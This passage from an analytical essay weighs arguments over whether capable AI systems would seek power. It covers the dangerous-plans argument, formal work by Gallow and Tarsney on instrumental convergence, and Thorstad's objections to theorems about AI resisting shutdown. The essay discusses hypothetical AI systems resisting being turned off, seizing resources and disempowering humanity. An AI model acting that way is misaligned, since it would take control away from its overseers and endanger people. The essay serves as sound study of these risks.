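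Others denied that chess is safe. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a powerful general-purpose system with the task of being the best at chess would eventually identify gaining resources or eliminating its opponents as options. Ordinary chess programs don't do this because their designers can specify every legal move and restrict the program to those moves. Ngo agreed that a powerful general system would be dangerous with almost any task, but said he was asking what the *first* system able to do a given task would be like. More agentic systems might do the task better, he said, but a less agentic one might still do it very well.

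Ngo also gave a reason for hope, arguing that an AI system could be much better at science than at taking over the world. Evolution shaped humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for abstract thought, which is why machines can beat them at chess so easily, but an AI system could have the opposite balance. He accepted that this would stop helping once systems became capable enough to do both.

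Nate Soares argued that for most ambitious tasks there is no complete plan for an oracle to write down, because the right next step depends on results nobody has seen yet. A full plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and each branch would need its own new theory to explain that result. A usable plan would instead include running a system that looks at the results and decides what to do next, and people would still have to ensure that this system had the right goals. Soares thought that curing cancer might be an exception, since a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough.

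This strengthens the case that a hard task needs a planner somewhere, but doesn't show what goal that planner would have. The report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* tries to identify which tasks need a planner. It calls a task hard if very few possible sequences of actions succeed, people can describe the result they want but not the steps, and the obstacles along the way are new and varied. A system can't have memorised a response to every obstacle, so it must work out new strategies as it goes and recognise which ones lead to the result. Chess doesn't meet this description, because its rules never change.

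The report's list of comparable projects includes the Manhattan Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DaemonicSigil would presumably have considered that proof a safe task, since mathematics is so isolated from the world. A task can thus demand new strategies without giving the system any reason to interfere with people. The dangerous-plans argument needs both the report's conditions, which explain why a capable system would need to plan, and DaemonicSigil's, which explain when its plans would involve people. As the report acknowledges, tasks meet such conditions to different degrees.

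### Whether power is convergent

In his formal work on "instrumental divergence," Dmitri Gallow finds some convergent goals, including a tendency to keep options open, but argues that seeking power in any troubling sense isn't among them. Thorstad reports that Gallow shows very few goals are convergent once we place a few constraints on what we may assume about an agent's desires. Gallow also points out that disempowering people might remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that tends to keep an option open need not do everything it can to preserve it.

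Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means being able to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is useful to every agent, but we can't use this to predict what agents will do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney looks for a definition that avoids this problem. His agents maximise expected utility. He assumes almost nothing about their goals, only that all arrangements of values among the outcomes are equally likely, that no range of values is impossible, and that every agent prefers some outcomes to others. An agent's power in a situation depends on the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there.

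Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every possibility another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, though not certain to. Filling the tank, for example, adds possibilities that the grower wants and the neighbour doesn't. If the situation expands the possibilities in every direction, as a general-purpose resource like money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney also proves a weaker result for some cases in which the larger set of possibilities contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as with the two doors.

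His main negative result is that no ranking of *all* situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets the agent raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. Consider two agents:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
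|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes good (1) and one bad (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome good (1) and three bad (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Ranking the two options by power can't predict both choices, so we need to know how common each type of agent is to say which option a random agent will prefer.

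Most real choices gain some possibilities and lose others, so Tarsney thinks convergence may often be of little use for prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. Absolute power would let an agent get whatever it wanted most, so almost any agent would find it attractive unless its prospects were already very good or it would lose a lot by trying. The result would matter much less in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody could get close to absolute power.

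An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, like the neighbour and the grower with the tank. Tarsney leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems would be close to random.

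### From usefulness to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. That version would have to be that most agents will pursue power so far that the result is catastrophic, which is a stronger claim than that power helps with most goals or that most agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

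One of his objections is that the theorems about shutdown may suggest that a system whose goals conflict with human control would resist being turned off, but they don't show that systems will have such goals. An agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales also has more power, in Turner's sense, when it is better able to do so.

Thorstad raises another objection by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger would have an easy fix. They could instead say that a sensible agent would value these states alike because they are much the same, but then the number of states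 would no longer be a guide to what the agent will do.

The two-door example shows the difficulty. Suppose we divide the lone end state behind the second door into four versions that differ only in the colour of a lamp. If the agent values all seven states independently, the best one lies behind the second door with probability 4/7. If it doesn't care about lamps, the probability is still 1/4. Counting states is informative only if we know which differences matter to the agent. A defender could reasonably reply that many states of the world outside a switched-off computer differ in ways that matter for most goals, while the states of Dreamland do not. That seems right, but it is a substantive claim about goals that the theorems don't establish.

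Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values shows little about how likely the agent was to have other values. He would help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime. But he was never close to becoming a murderer, and listing more crimes doesn't change that. A system that is fairly good at learning values and reasonably well trained might likewise have been unlikely to end up with most of the rearranged goals.

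This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as forecasts. It is harder to say whether the comparison with Thorstad's upbringing holds for AI systems. He reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI argues that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, and that training tends to instil rough substitutes for the intended goal. MIRI compares these substitutes to the human taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. One model's answer to one question can't settle this, since MIRI and Thorstad would both expect a capable model to be able to give the right answer.

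### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement depends on how goals are distributed among the systems people actually build. If small changes in training could easily have produced almost any arrangement of values, counting arrangements is a fair guide to the risk. If training strongly favours some goals, as the designers of the lone end state did, the count can mislead. Turner suggests a partial test: change what a simulated environment rewards and see whether the trained system's behaviour changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the theorems about retargeting give no reason to expect power-seeking from that training process. Unfortunately, a process that is easy to redirect is also more useful, so developers have a reason to want the property that makes the theorems apply.

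The dangerous-plans argument depends more on how a system selects its plans than on which plans would work. Researchers would need to know which plans the system generates and what makes it reject one, because two systems with the same goal and the same list of working plans can pose very different risks.

The main remaining question is how much less likely a harmless plan is to succeed than a harmful one. Suppose the best harmful plan for some task works 90% of the time and the best harmless one 60%. A planner that scores success as 1 and subtracts h for carrying out a harmful plan will choose the harmless one if h is above 0.3. If the harmless plan worked 85% of the time, an h just above 0.05 would be enough. If no harmless plan worked at all, h would have to be above 0.9 to rule out the harmful plan, and the planner would then not attempt the task. Unlike the success rates, h is a property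 of the planner rather than of the plans. Competition could favour developers whose systems have a low h, because those systems would succeed more often, but this is also a claim about which planners people will choose to build.
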